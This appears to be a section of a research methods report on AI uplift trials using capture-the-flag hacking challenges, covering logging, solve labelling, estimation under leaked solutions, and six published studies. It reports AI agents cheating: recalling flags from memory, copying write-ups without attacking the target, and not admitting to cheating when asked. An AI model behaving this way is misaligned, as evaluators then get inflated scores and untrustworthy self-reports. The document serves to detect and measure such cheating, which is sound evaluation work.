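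It makes sense for the team running an uplift trial to publish each challenge once it stops using it. With the paper, the team can release a cryptographic hash of each withheld file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but when the files come out two or three years later, anyone can recompute it and confirm that these are the files the participants attempted. Other researchers can then try to reproduce the original result by using the challenges offline with models whose training data ended before the files were released, for as long as those models are available.

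## Checking solves and adjusting the estimate after the trial

Some solutions will probably reach participants whatever precautions the researchers take. After the trial, they can try to establish where each correct flag came from, then work out how much leaked solutions could have changed the measured uplift. This requires records that can't be reconstructed later, so recording has to start with the first session.

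### What to record in both arms

At a minimum, a trial should keep a list of submissions with their times. In *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*, Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022) logged answers, times and network addresses for homework in a security course with 207 students, and found seven suspicious cases. They had no record of the commands students typed, so they couldn't be sure who had cheated. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) reports that in an earlier course, the contest platform didn't log when a student opened a challenge, which made it hard to tell how long a solve had taken.

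A trial team should record more than this:

- every submission, right or wrong, and the time at which each participant opened each challenge
- every command and its output, and every file the participant downloaded
- browser history, with a saved copy of each page, because pages change
- a video of the screen, which fills gaps in the other logs
- in the AI arm, the full conversation, including searches and commands the AI ran, and the exact model version.

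Studying such records is usually called log analysis when an agent works alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines it as covering the agent's inputs, step-by-step execution and outputs. In a human trial, the participant is part of the execution, so the analysis needs more than the AI conversation.

The records soon become too long to read in full. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, the 20 participants with AI produced 277 AI traces containing 106,593 log entries, in addition to the screen recordings.

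The AI arm also tends to leave a fuller record, which makes leaks easier to spot there. Yu and colleagues used screen recordings and AI traces to check for actions against machines outside the permitted scope, and found them for 15 of the 20 participants with AI and 2 of the 20 without. Better records alone probably can't explain a gap that large, but they could easily explain a difference of a few leaked solves. Logging commands and web pages in the control arm reduces the problem.

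### Sorting solves by where the flag came from

Reviewers can give each correct submission one of four labels. The examples are from Night Ferry, where the solution is to change the ticket number to 1.

| Label | What the record shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out | Steps that lead from the challenge to the flag, with no earlier contact with a solution | The participant buys ticket 1042, tries 1041, sees a stranger's ticket and then tries 1 |
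| Looked up | A solution or flag arriving from outside before the solve | The AI opens a write-up, and the participant requests ticket 1 a minute later |
| Recalled | The AI giving a flag or an arbitrary detail that nothing in the challenge or the search log could have supplied | The AI quotes the flag before anybody has opened the site |
| Unclear | A gap in the record, or a correct step with no visible reason | The participant's first request is for ticket 1 |

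The label should depend on where the solution first appeared. If a participant finds a write-up and pastes it into the AI system, which then writes the attack, the solve is "looked up" even though the AI did most of the work.

Two people should label each solve separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Yu and colleagues did this when they rated the severity of 128 security findings, and the first two experts agreed on 115. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which arm a solve came from. An AI conversation reveals the arm, but they can make a first judgement from the commands and web pages alone.

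If a challenge accidentally leaves its flag in plain view, the researchers should drop that challenge from both arms instead of relabelling the solves of the people who noticed the flag, because anyone in either arm could have read it.

### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag

The most thorough published attempt at this kind of sorting is CTF-ABACUS, which Milner and colleagues released in August 2026. It deals with agents working alone. They ran six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a small benchmark called CTFTiny and a Hack The Box collection, with a limit of $3 per attempt. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

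CTF-ABACUS processes each trace in five steps:

1. It puts the agent's actions and their outputs in time order.
2. A language model labels every action with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw, and with a specific technique.
3. The software finds where the correct flag first appears, which may be in output from the target, in outside material or only in the agent's reasoning.
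4. A language model looks for the first action that genuinely attacks the target.
5. If the flag came from the target after such an action, the solve counts as genuine. If it appeared only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides whether the agent derived, remembered or guessed it.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged all the traces, so that any bias in either judge towards models from its own family could be detected. The main results use Claude's judgements.

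| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| By deriving it in its reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| By reading it where the task had left it exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| By recalling it | 9 | 0.9% |
| By looking it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| By a leak from the run's own context, by a guess, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Badly built tasks accounted for nearly nine times as many flags as recall and lookup combined. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, so the share on one benchmark is a poor guide to the share on another.

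Two cases show what the tool catches. One is the DeepSeek run described earlier, in which the agent searched the local machine, found only empty files, and then gave the flag from memory after its downloads failed.

In the other case, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on Back to the Past, the Cybench challenge with the exposed editing history. The agent couldn't reach the site either. It found the write-up, which contained both the method and the flag, in the contest organisers' public GitHub repository. It carried out none of the steps on the target.

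Both agents turned to a shortcut after the network failed. In a trial, repeated connection errors before a correct flag are a good reason to read that record closely and check whether other participants had the same fault.

To check the labels, security researchers judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with the tool on 93.5% of genuine solves and 86.7% of attempts where the flag came from the target without a demonstrated attack. This is decent agreement, though the second percentage can't be based on more than a few dozen cases.

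### Remembered methods that look like real solves

If a model has memorised the write-up for Back to the Past and the site is working, it can download the site's `.git` folder, go to the right version and read the flag. CTF-ABACUS would record this as a genuine solve because the model attacked the target and then got the flag from it.

In the nine recalled-flag cases, a model remembered the flag itself. Far more solves could have depended on a remembered method, but these data can't show how many. The same rule, as Milner and colleagues state it, would also credit an agent that read a write-up and followed its instructions.

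This helps explain why Kouremetis and colleagues got such a different result. They found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 solves on Cybench (37.1%) when the instructions didn't forbid it. Their agents had web search tools, and the researchers counted any search for a write-up or for the contest's name, whether or not the agent then attacked the target. That rule catches more lookups, but also solves in which the search made no difference.

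A trial team can identify solves that used a looked-up write-up by checking the search log before examining the attack. Memorised solutions are harder to identify. An AI system that immediately suggests checking the `.git` folder may remember the write-up or may only know the technique, so "unclear" is often the accurate label for such a solve.

### Keywords, AI judges and human reviewers

A keyword search would take much less work than reading traces. Milner and colleagues tested one that found the command that first produced the flag and classified the solve from words in that command. It marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two groups. For example, `strings ./binary` prints the readable text inside a program, which may be a sensible step in an analysis or may reveal a flag that the challenge's author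 forgot to hide. To tell which, the reviewer has to know what came before the command and what it returned.

Summaries of a whole run did little better. The best single measure scored 0.617 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Keywords are still useful for finding passages to read. Kouremetis and colleagues first had a language model judge each transcript, but it missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files around step 200. They then added a deliberately broad keyword search, had the model recheck each match in context, and sent the remaining disagreements to a person.

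AI judges still make mistakes. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming tasks, reports that GPT-5 missed 16.7% of cheating cases and wrongly accused 1% of honest runs. It quotes the same miss rate for METR's judge, with 4.6% of honest runs wrongly accused. In a trial with 84 solves, 18 of which used a leak, a judge with METR's error rates would find 15 of the 18 and wrongly accuse about three of the 66 honest ones. A person should therefore read every accusation, along with a random sample of the solves that the judge passed.

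Asking the AI system whether it cheated is no substitute for checking its solves. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, and described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

### Solve times as evidence about people

A very short solve time can show that somebody skipped a step. Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang estimated how quickly an expert who already knew the answer could complete each step without a mistake. For one challenge, their estimate was 75 seconds. Seven students submitted its flag 9 to 53 seconds after solving the previous challenge, and they couldn't have started earlier because the platform kept the challenge locked until then.

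The same logs showed 11 solves in which the student had never downloaded a file that the challenge required, and eight cases in which a student entered a flag for the wrong challenge. When instructors questioned students about suspicious submissions, three admitted using flags from classmates. Others said they had discussed the approach in a group and then solved the challenge separately.

A fast solve can have a cause other than copying. In the later course, three students took 58 seconds on a task with a minimum time of 45 seconds. The task was to capture a secret from network traffic, but another student later admitted to printing the file that contained it. The fast students may have done the same, in which case their times resulted from a fault in the task rather than from copying.

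An organiser of RITSEC's 2026 contest, which banned solving challenges with AI, describes using solve times in a similar way. Several challenges were meant to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI system almost no time. The organisers noted how soon after the start a team solved one, and treated a fast solve only as a reason to look at the team's other submissions. The contest also required teams to submit flags as soon as they found them, so no team could explain a burst of solves by saying it had saved up its flags.

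In an uplift trial, this method could help catch control participants who secretly use AI. Speed is much weaker evidence of cheating in the AI arm, where a two-minute solve may be the effect the trial is meant to measure. Removing every fast solve from both arms would discard many honest ones from the AI arm and make the measured uplift too low. A slow solve doesn't rule out the use of a write-up in either arm, since people often look for one after hours of failure.

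### Asking participants how they did it

The RITSEC organisers also asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. According to the same account, teams that had done the work explained it readily and often had opinions about parts of the challenge. Most of the others sent polished text and scripts that had clearly come from an AI system. The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, mostly for submitting plausible flags that an AI system had made up. About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded.

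One successful appeal in 20 doesn't establish the error rate, because the organisers had no recordings to check their decisions against, and a wrongly disqualified team might not have appealed. The organiser doubts that the methods will keep working for long.

Asking participants to explain their solves is a weaker check in an AI arm, because they are allowed to hand the work to the AI. Tang and colleagues found that contestants increasingly gave whole tasks to the AI as their event went on. A participant who does this may be unable to explain an honest solve.

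In the control arm, the questions can be quite revealing if they come within a few minutes of the submission. For Night Ferry, an interviewer might ask:

- What made you look at the ticket number?
- What did you try that didn't work?
- What would you do if the numbers were long and random?

Someone who has read a good write-up carefully could answer the first and third. Failed attempts are harder to invent, and the interviewer can compare them with the command log. It makes sense to interview a random sample as well as the people under suspicion. In the later of the two university courses, instructors chose four students at random to demonstrate their solutions, which is how they learned about the printed file.

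### Why deleting suspect solves misleads

Once the labels are complete, the suspect solves are those that reviewers labelled looked up, recalled or unclear. Estimating uplift requires working out how many of these attempts would have succeeded without the leak. Evaluators of AI agents often throw out suspect runs instead. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes audits that look for particular violations and disqualify the runs that contain them. That may be a fair penalty in a ranking of models, but it doesn't provide the number needed for an uplift estimate.

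Suppose each arm has 100 attempts. The AI arm has 48 solves, 10 of them suspect, and the control arm has 36, 8 of them suspect.

| Treatment of the suspect solves | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as solves | 48 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 12 points |
| Count them as failures | 38 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 10 points |
| Remove the attempts altogether | 38 of 90 | 28 of 92 | 11.8 points |
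| Failures in the AI arm, solves in the control arm | 38 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 2 points |
| Solves in the AI arm, failures in the control arm | 48 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 20 points |

Counting suspect solves as failures is right only if everybody who used a leaked solution would otherwise have failed, and that assumption can be badly wrong. In an experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 23 challenges when there was no rule against cheating, but 11 of those solves involved cheating. Counting them as failures gives a score of 8. When an ordinary instruction forbade cheating, the model solved 20 challenges with no sign of cheating. Chance can move a model's result by about four challenges between runs but cannot plausibly explain a difference of 12, so most of the 11 suspect solves were probably within the model's ability.

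Removing attempts in which someone looked up a solution assumes that, without the solution, they would have succeeded as often as the remaining attempts in the same arm. People who look up a solution are often stuck, so their attempts would probably have succeeded less often.

Removing attempts that used a write-up also undoes part of the randomisation. A novice who gets stuck without AI might search for a write-up, and the researchers would remove the attempt. In the AI arm, the same novice might ask the model for help instead and still fail, and the attempt would stay in. The control arm would then lose a weak participant whom the AI arm would have kept, so the two arms would no longer be comparable.

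*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing arms within a category that the treatment can affect generally has no causal meaning. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that people often make this comparison by accident when they drop incomplete records. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) shows that labels taken from AI conversations have the same problem, because the conversations happen after researchers assign the treatment.

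An estimate can depend mostly on how cheating attempts are counted. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks were left with no data. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

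### Reporting a range

In the example, the estimate could be as low as 2 points or as high as 20, depending on how the suspect attempts would have gone without the leak. The 2-point figure assumes that every suspect attempt in the AI arm would have failed and every one in the control arm would have succeeded. The 20-point figure assumes the opposite. Neither is likely, but reporting both shows how much the conclusion depends on guesses about 18 attempts.

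Reviewing the recordings more closely can narrow the range. If they show that six of the eight suspect control participants had made no progress before they opened a write-up, it's reasonable to count those six as failures. At most 30 control attempts would then count as successes, which would raise the lower limit from 2 points to 8.

The range doesn't cover leaks that the reviewers missed. The bias formula gives the totals of 48 and 36 when the true uplift is 15 points and both arms get half of the available solutions. In that case, leaks added 13 solves to the AI arm and 16 to the control arm. If reviewers caught 10 of the 13 but only 8 of the 16, perhaps because the AI arm kept better logs, counting the suspect solves as failures would lower the estimate from 12 points to 10, further from the true 15.

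The true figure can also fall outside the range if leaks were missed. If five of the 38 apparently genuine AI solves relied on remembered methods and would otherwise have failed, the lower limit would be minus 3 points.

The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If all the attempts were independent, a 95% interval around the 12 points would run from about −2 to 26. Allowing for sampling error at both ends of the 2-to-20 range would widen that range to about −11 to 33. The real interval would be even wider because each participant makes several attempts.

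Drug trials have a similar difficulty when patients stop a treatment or take another one. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls these "intercurrent events" and asks researchers to say how their question treats them. A summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists several approaches, three of which fit leaked solutions well:

- Under a *treatment policy* approach, the result stands whatever happened. This suits a trial about known flaws, where attackers could find published exploits too, and gives 12 points.
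- Under a *composite* approach, using a leak counts as failing. This gives 10 points, but it measures honest success rather than what people could have done.
- Under a *hypothetical* approach, the researchers estimate what would have happened without the leak. This suits a trial about new targets, and here the answer lies somewhere between 2 and 20 points if the labels are complete.

### Comparing exposed and fresh challenges

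If a trial includes both exposed and fresh challenges, researchers can check for the effect of leaks without labelling any solves. They calculate the uplift separately for each set. If the sets are otherwise alike, the difference between the two uplifts is the effect of the leaks, including remembered methods that no trace would reveal.

Suppose neither arm has web access, and the model can recall solutions to half of the exposed challenges.

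| | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed challenges | 67.5% | 20% | 47.5 points |
| Fresh challenges | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

The gap of 32.5 points is good evidence of recall if the two sets were equally difficult. The control arm's results suggest they were, because people without AI or the web solved 20% of each set.

The two sets of challenges must also be equally difficult for people with AI. Tang and colleagues found that agents could manage some challenges that were hard for people, and vice versa. If the exposed challenges are older and use more textbook flaws, AI might help more on them even if the model remembered none of the solutions. One way to check is to take an older model whose training cutoff predates all the challenges and run it on both sets without web access. If it does equally well on both, a difference in difficulty becomes a less likely explanation.

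The comparison is harder to interpret when both arms can use the open web. If each arm finds solutions to half of the exposed challenges, the control arm solves 60% of those challenges and the AI arm 67.5%. The uplift is then 7.5 points on the exposed challenges and still 15 on the fresh ones. But the control arm's higher solve rate on exposed challenges, 60% compared with 20% on fresh ones, could mean that people found write-ups or that the exposed challenges were easier. The solve rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

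Difficulty figures from the original contests are only a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues rate Cybench tasks by the time the first team needed. For Back to the Past they use 32 minutes, the time at which the organisers announced that ten teams had already solved it. For another HKCert challenge, they had to guess that it was released four hours into the contest. A better method is to write or choose the fresh challenges to match the exposed ones in category and technique, and to try both sets on a few people who have seen neither.

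The comparison also needs a fair number of challenges. If the uplift varies between challenges with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier budget example, the gap has a standard error of about 11.5 points with six challenges in each set. That is small enough to detect a gap of 32.5 points but not one of 7.5.

If there are enough fresh challenges, the simplest approach is to report the uplift on them as the main result for new targets and use the exposed challenges as a check. This avoids the problem with deleting suspect solves, because the researchers choose the fresh challenges before the trial and use the same set for both arms.

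### What to fix in advance and what to report

Every choice described above can move the result by several points, so a team that makes them after seeing the solve rates could, even without meaning to, pick the answer it expected. ECRIN's summary says that trial protocols should name the main question, the main method of estimation and the planned alternatives. Before the first session, a CTF trial should settle:

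- whether the question concerns known flaws or new targets
- which challenges count as fresh and which as exposed
- the rule for each label, with worked examples, and who does the labelling
- how the main estimate treats looked-up, recalled and unclear solves
- what happens to attempts with missing recordings
- the grounds for dropping a challenge from both arms.

The published result should then let a reader redo the calculation. It should give:

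- attempts and correct flags in each arm, before any adjustment
- the number of solves with each label in each arm, and the number of failed attempts that involved a lookup
- the uplift with suspect solves counted as successes and as failures, and the two extremes
- the uplift on exposed and fresh challenges separately, with the evidence that they were equally difficult
- how often reviewers agreed, and how many of the solves that an AI judge passed a person also read
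- any change of model during the trial, any AI use in the control arm, and how many people in each arm broke the rules.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the items in the last point among threats that can spoil a comparison even when researchers assigned participants at random. Failed lookups belong in the report too, because they help show how often participants looked for solutions, not only how often they found them.

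## How published human trials dealt with available solutions

Readers rarely get to see a trial's recordings, so they have to judge the risk of leaks from the published account. Six studies in which people worked on hacking tasks with AI show how much such accounts reveal. The same questions apply to each:

- Had anybody published solutions to the challenges?
- Could the participants in each arm search the web?
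- Could the model have seen the solutions in training?
- Did the researchers check how participants reached their results?
- If a solution did leak, would it have raised or lowered the measured uplift?

In three of the studies, the researchers assigned AI access at random. In the others, everybody had AI for the second half of the session, everybody had it throughout, or teams decided whether to use it.

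### Challenges of unknown origin

In 2024, Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B would help people attack computer systems. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's employees, half experts in offensive security and half from other technical jobs. Each volunteer spent an hour on a Hack The Box challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama in a chat window. The researchers divided each attack into phases, such as exploring the network, finding a flaw, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges, and counted how many phases each person completed.

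With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant. Llama 3 405B is far behind current models, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but the study's design is still instructive.

All the volunteers worked without Llama in the first hour and with it in the second. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may have applied what they learned in the first hour to the second, which would make Llama look more useful than it was. Practice alone could explain the novices' gain. If they completed 40% of the phases in the first hour and practice raised this to 49% in the second, that would be a 22% increase with no help from Llama. Other effects may have made Llama look less useful. Some second sessions may have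 run into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers hesitated to interrupt Llama's long answers because they wanted the study's observers to see the full output.

Because the order was fixed, the effect of a published solution could also be mistaken for an effect of AI. In the first hour, without Llama, volunteers could use search engines such as Google and Bing, and walkthroughs of older challenges on practice platforms are often easy to find. Wan and colleagues don't name the two challenges or say whether walkthroughs existed, whether Llama might have trained on them, or whether volunteers could still search during the second hour. They also don't say whether everybody attempted the same challenge first. If everybody did, and only the second challenge had a public walkthrough, volunteers who found it would have made Llama look helpful even if they never used it. Giving half of the volunteers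 Llama in the first hour, and reversing the order of the challenges for half of each group, would have prevented this.

It's unlikely that many novices followed a complete walkthrough. An hour should be long enough to follow one, yet none of the 31 novices completed every phase in either hour. That would be surprising if more than about 10% of them had a full solution they could use. One participant complained that Llama "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt", which is slight evidence that it hadn't memorised the solutions, since a model that had memorised a walkthrough could have named the exploit. But this is only one person's comment, and the researchers report no systematic check of how people completed the phases.

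Walkthroughs that were equally easy to find in both hours would probably have reduced the novices' gain, while solutions that only Llama supplied would have increased it.

RAND's trial for AISI, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, avoided the problem of a fixed order. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI and compared them with the other half, who had none. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains that participants had to complete from start to finish.

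On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. For example, if half of the participants were novices (about 39 per arm) and their completion rates were 30% and 48%, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −3 to 39 points.

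Aguirre and colleagues don't say in their public summary how RAND made or obtained the challenges, whether solutions were public, or what web access either arm had. They also don't mention any check on how participants reached their answers. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether leaked solutions affected the 18 points, or in which direction. RAND later ran AI agents on the same challenges, but that doesn't settle the question.

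Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, so solutions to those can't have been easy to get, and the doubt about leaked solutions mostly concerns the easiest chain. Suppose AI gave no real help on that chain and 30% of novices in either arm would have completed it without a leak. For leaks alone to produce an 18-point difference, about a quarter of the novices in the AI arm would have had to get a working solution while nobody in the control arm did. That would be a large leak if people had to find the solution themselves, but a model that had memorised it could have given it to all of them.

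The novices gained most on the first questions of the chains. A complete leaked solution should have helped at least as much with later questions, so help with getting started explains this pattern better, although a partial write-up could also have produced it.

Completion times are harder to interpret. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though the difference for novices wasn't statistically significant. AI may have helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, so the finishers in the two arms may not be comparable. Copying a solution would also shorten the times, so the recordings would be more informative than the averages.

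Refusals could also have increased leaks. About one in five people with AI had to follow up at least three times after a model refused to answer, which gave them a reason to look for a walkthrough instead if the rules allowed searching.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise uplift benchmarks for offensive hacking. If that meant sharing one set of challenges, the set would stop being a useful test sooner. Using a common procedure with separate challenges would avoid this but would make results somewhat less comparable.

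### Live contests without random assignment

The organisers of a 24-hour contest on the campus of William & Mary, an American university, avoided most of these doubts by using new challenges. Tang and colleagues, from the university and IBM, report that all 17 were written for the event with support from a security company and had never been released before. What the contestants could search for therefore mattered much less.

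There was probably also little risk that contestants would solve challenges from memory. Of the 41 participants, 17 had never entered a CTF contest and only five had entered five or more, so few would have known many older challenges with similar solutions. Teams could still have passed flags to one another during the event, since using new challenges doesn't prevent that.

Each volunteer received an account on an AI assistant called CTFriend, which recorded their prompts and the model's replies. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 of these messages. Such logs can show whether a solution came from the AI, but not what a contestant heard from another team.

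Every volunteer had the assistant, so the study doesn't estimate uplift. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't provide an estimate either. Less skilled contestants often repeated a prompt in the hope of a better answer, so heavy use could mean that someone was stuck. People with little hacking knowledge but much experience of AI scored competitively, while people with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. This suggests that skill with AI matters, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

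The comparison between people and autonomous agents is more reliable. The researchers ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same challenges during the contest, so the agents couldn't have benefited from write-ups that players posted afterwards.

In NeuroGrid, Hack The Box's November 2025 contest, each team chose whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, a briefing for security executives, compares 120 AI teams with 958 human-only teams over 72 hours. People supervised the AI agents. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, against 46% of the human-only teams.

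These percentages leave out teams that registered but never attempted a challenge. Of all 156 registered AI teams, 56% solved at least one challenge, compared with 33% of all 1,337 registered human-only teams. Including every registered team therefore narrows the gap from about 27 percentage points to 23. Researchers running a randomised trial would normally count everyone they had assigned, because AI access can affect who makes an attempt.

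Hack The Box calculated its headline figure, that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate, by dividing the AI teams' rate by the human teams' rate on each challenge and averaging the 36 ratios. This can give a very different impression from uplift in percentage points:

| Difficulty | AI teams | Human-only teams | AI rate ÷ human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.2 | 23.5 points |
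| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 3.4 | 14.2 points |

The ratio of AI to human solve rates is higher on the easy challenges, but the difference between the rates is smaller. The ratio is also very sensitive to leaks on hard challenges. If 1% of human teams solve a challenge and one of the 120 AI teams copies the flag, the ratio for that challenge rises by more than 0.8, but the difference rises by less than one percentage point.

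Hack The Box calls the contest a "controlled comparison", and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* refers to a "controlled dataset", but nobody controlled which teams had AI. Teams that had a working agent ready may have been more skilled or better funded than the others.

The briefing contains nothing on whether the challenges were new, what the teams could look up, or whether anyone checked how they got their flags. If the challenges were new, existing write-ups can't have mattered much, and differences between the teams are a bigger concern than leaks.

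Solve times might help reveal copied flags, but the two accounts of NeuroGrid differ on whether AI teams were faster. Hack The Box reports that they were 43% faster, based on the median time for each challenge across all teams with a solve. Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower on average. A few very slow AI teams could explain the difference, since they would raise an average more than a median, but neither account gives a reason.

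### Challenges written for an experiment

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues combined random assignment with challenges written for the study. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two reverse engineering challenges, one imitating a server on which only the administrator can load files and the other an encrypted file manager. Each participant attempted both in random order, with the AI features turned off for one of the two, also chosen at random. Practice and differences between the challenges were therefore much less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI than in Meta's study.

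Participants explained in writing how somebody could obtain the flag, rather than submitting the flag itself. Two researchers independently graded each explanation from 0 to 8. Participants earned points for noticing, for example, that the server generates a key from the time, or that the file manager uses a standard encryption method called AES. The graders agreed completely on 82 of the 96 explanations.

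Written answers protect against leaked flags, which would have earned nothing under this system, but not against leaked write-ups, since a copied explanation could have earned full marks. They also reveal mistakes that a flag would hide. For example, three participants reported a flaw that didn't exist because the AI had suggested it.

With AI, the novices' average score per minute almost doubled, from about 0.04 points to 0.07, which was similar to the experts' rate. The experts hardly improved. Score per minute is a risky measure if solutions can leak, because someone who copies an explanation gets more points in less time. If one of the 24 novices had copied a seven-point answer in ten minutes while working without AI, the average without AI would have risen from 0.04 to nearly 0.07, hiding almost all of the gain.

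Basque and colleagues recorded each participant's virtual desktop and logged their clicks and the parts of the program they looked at, so a session like that should be easy to notice in the recordings. They excluded 3 of the original 51 participants: one who submitted an empty explanation, one who wrote irrelevant text, and one who broke the rules by running the program instead of only reading its code.

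The researchers wrote the challenges for the study, so the models are unlikely to have trained on the solutions. The models did know the standard methods used in the programs, but this was general technical knowledge rather than a leak of the solutions. One novice was impressed that the AI recognised an encoding and a cipher almost instantly, and naming such methods accounted for five of the 14 items on the two marking schemes.

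It's less clear what the participants could look up. The virtual desktop included a web browser, but the rules barred outside tools other than the code-analysis program and its AI plugin. Participants also worked remotely at times they chose, so someone could have asked a chatbot on their own computer during the challenge without AI, which would have made the AI look less useful.

The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, including students, so participants may also have known one another. If a participant explained a challenge to a friend, the friend was about equally likely to have been assigned that challenge with AI or without it. On average, such leaks would probably have reduced the measured gain from AI.

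Another limitation is that the trial used only two challenges. Across all sessions, both novices and experts scored over a point higher on the server challenge than on the file manager, but the researchers found no significant difference between the challenges when people worked without AI. This suggests that AI helped more with the server, in which case the average gain depends heavily on which challenges were used.

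Basque and colleagues have since published both challenges along with their software. Another team could use them to repeat the experiment with the original models, but should assume that newer models may have been trained on the challenges.

### Questioning the model about a test network

In the 40-person penetration test, Yu and colleagues checked whether the model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had memorised details of the network that participants would attack. They gave it the network's entry address and the exact name of the scenario, then asked six questions about details they had withheld from participants. The model answered none correctly and gave no other specific information that the researchers could verify. Like any negative result from questioning a model, this is only modest evidence that it had not memorised the details. The check is still a useful precaution, and neither Wan and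 colleagues nor the public summary by Aguirre and colleagues mentions a similar one.

Participants with AI made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more findings and a higher total severity score, although someone without AI had the highest individual score. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of the 20 without.

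There were no flags to score, so the researchers compared each claimed finding with the recorded evidence. They accepted 306 of 411 claims from the AI arm and 112 of 139 from the control arm. Without this check, the AI arm would have seemed to produce 3.0 times as many findings as the control arm, instead of 2.7. But a participant who copied a published exploit and ran it successfully would still have received credit.

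Published exploits may well have been available, because the network included named products such as SeaCMS, which runs websites, and JumpServer, which manages access to other machines. Yu and colleagues don't give a rule for web searches, so it's unclear whether either arm could look up known flaws in these products. They also don't say who built the network or whether anyone had used it before, so a walkthrough of it might exist.

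Of the 13 people with AI who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same web application, GoFinance. A memorised walkthrough could produce this pattern, but so could a model's tendency to reason the same way each time. The autonomous run makes recall less likely, because the model kept attacking SeaCMS and never reached an internal machine. If it had memorised the route through GoFinance, it would probably have used it, but a single run can't rule out recall.

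Two people without AI got in through the network's gateway instead, a route that never worked for anyone with AI. They may have worked out the route themselves or known about a similar flaw. Every participant had a separate copy of the network, so nobody could take over an earlier participant's access.

### The six studies compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the published account leaves the point open, or the public summary in the case of RAND's trial.

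| Study | Who had AI | Were solutions public? | Web search | Could the model have seen solutions? | Check on results | Effect of a leak on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, Meta employees | Everyone, always in the second hour | Not stated | Available without AI; not stated with AI | Not stated | Observers, but no reported check for copying | Up or down, depending on which hour it affected |
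| Aguirre and colleagues, RAND trial | Half, at random | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Up if only the AI arm had solutions; probably down if both arms did |
| Tang and colleagues, campus contest | Every volunteer | No | No write-ups to find | No | Logs of AI conversations | None, because there was no uplift estimate |
| Hack The Box, NeuroGrid | Teams that chose it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Up or down, but differences between teams probably matter more |
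| Basque and colleagues, reverse engineering | Everyone, on one challenge chosen at random | No | Unclear | Unlikely | Graded explanations and recorded sessions | Probably down if participants shared answers |
| Yu and colleagues, penetration test | One person in each pair, at random | Not stated | Not stated | No sign of it in six questions | Findings compared with recorded evidence | Up if the model remembered a solution; probably down if both arms had one |
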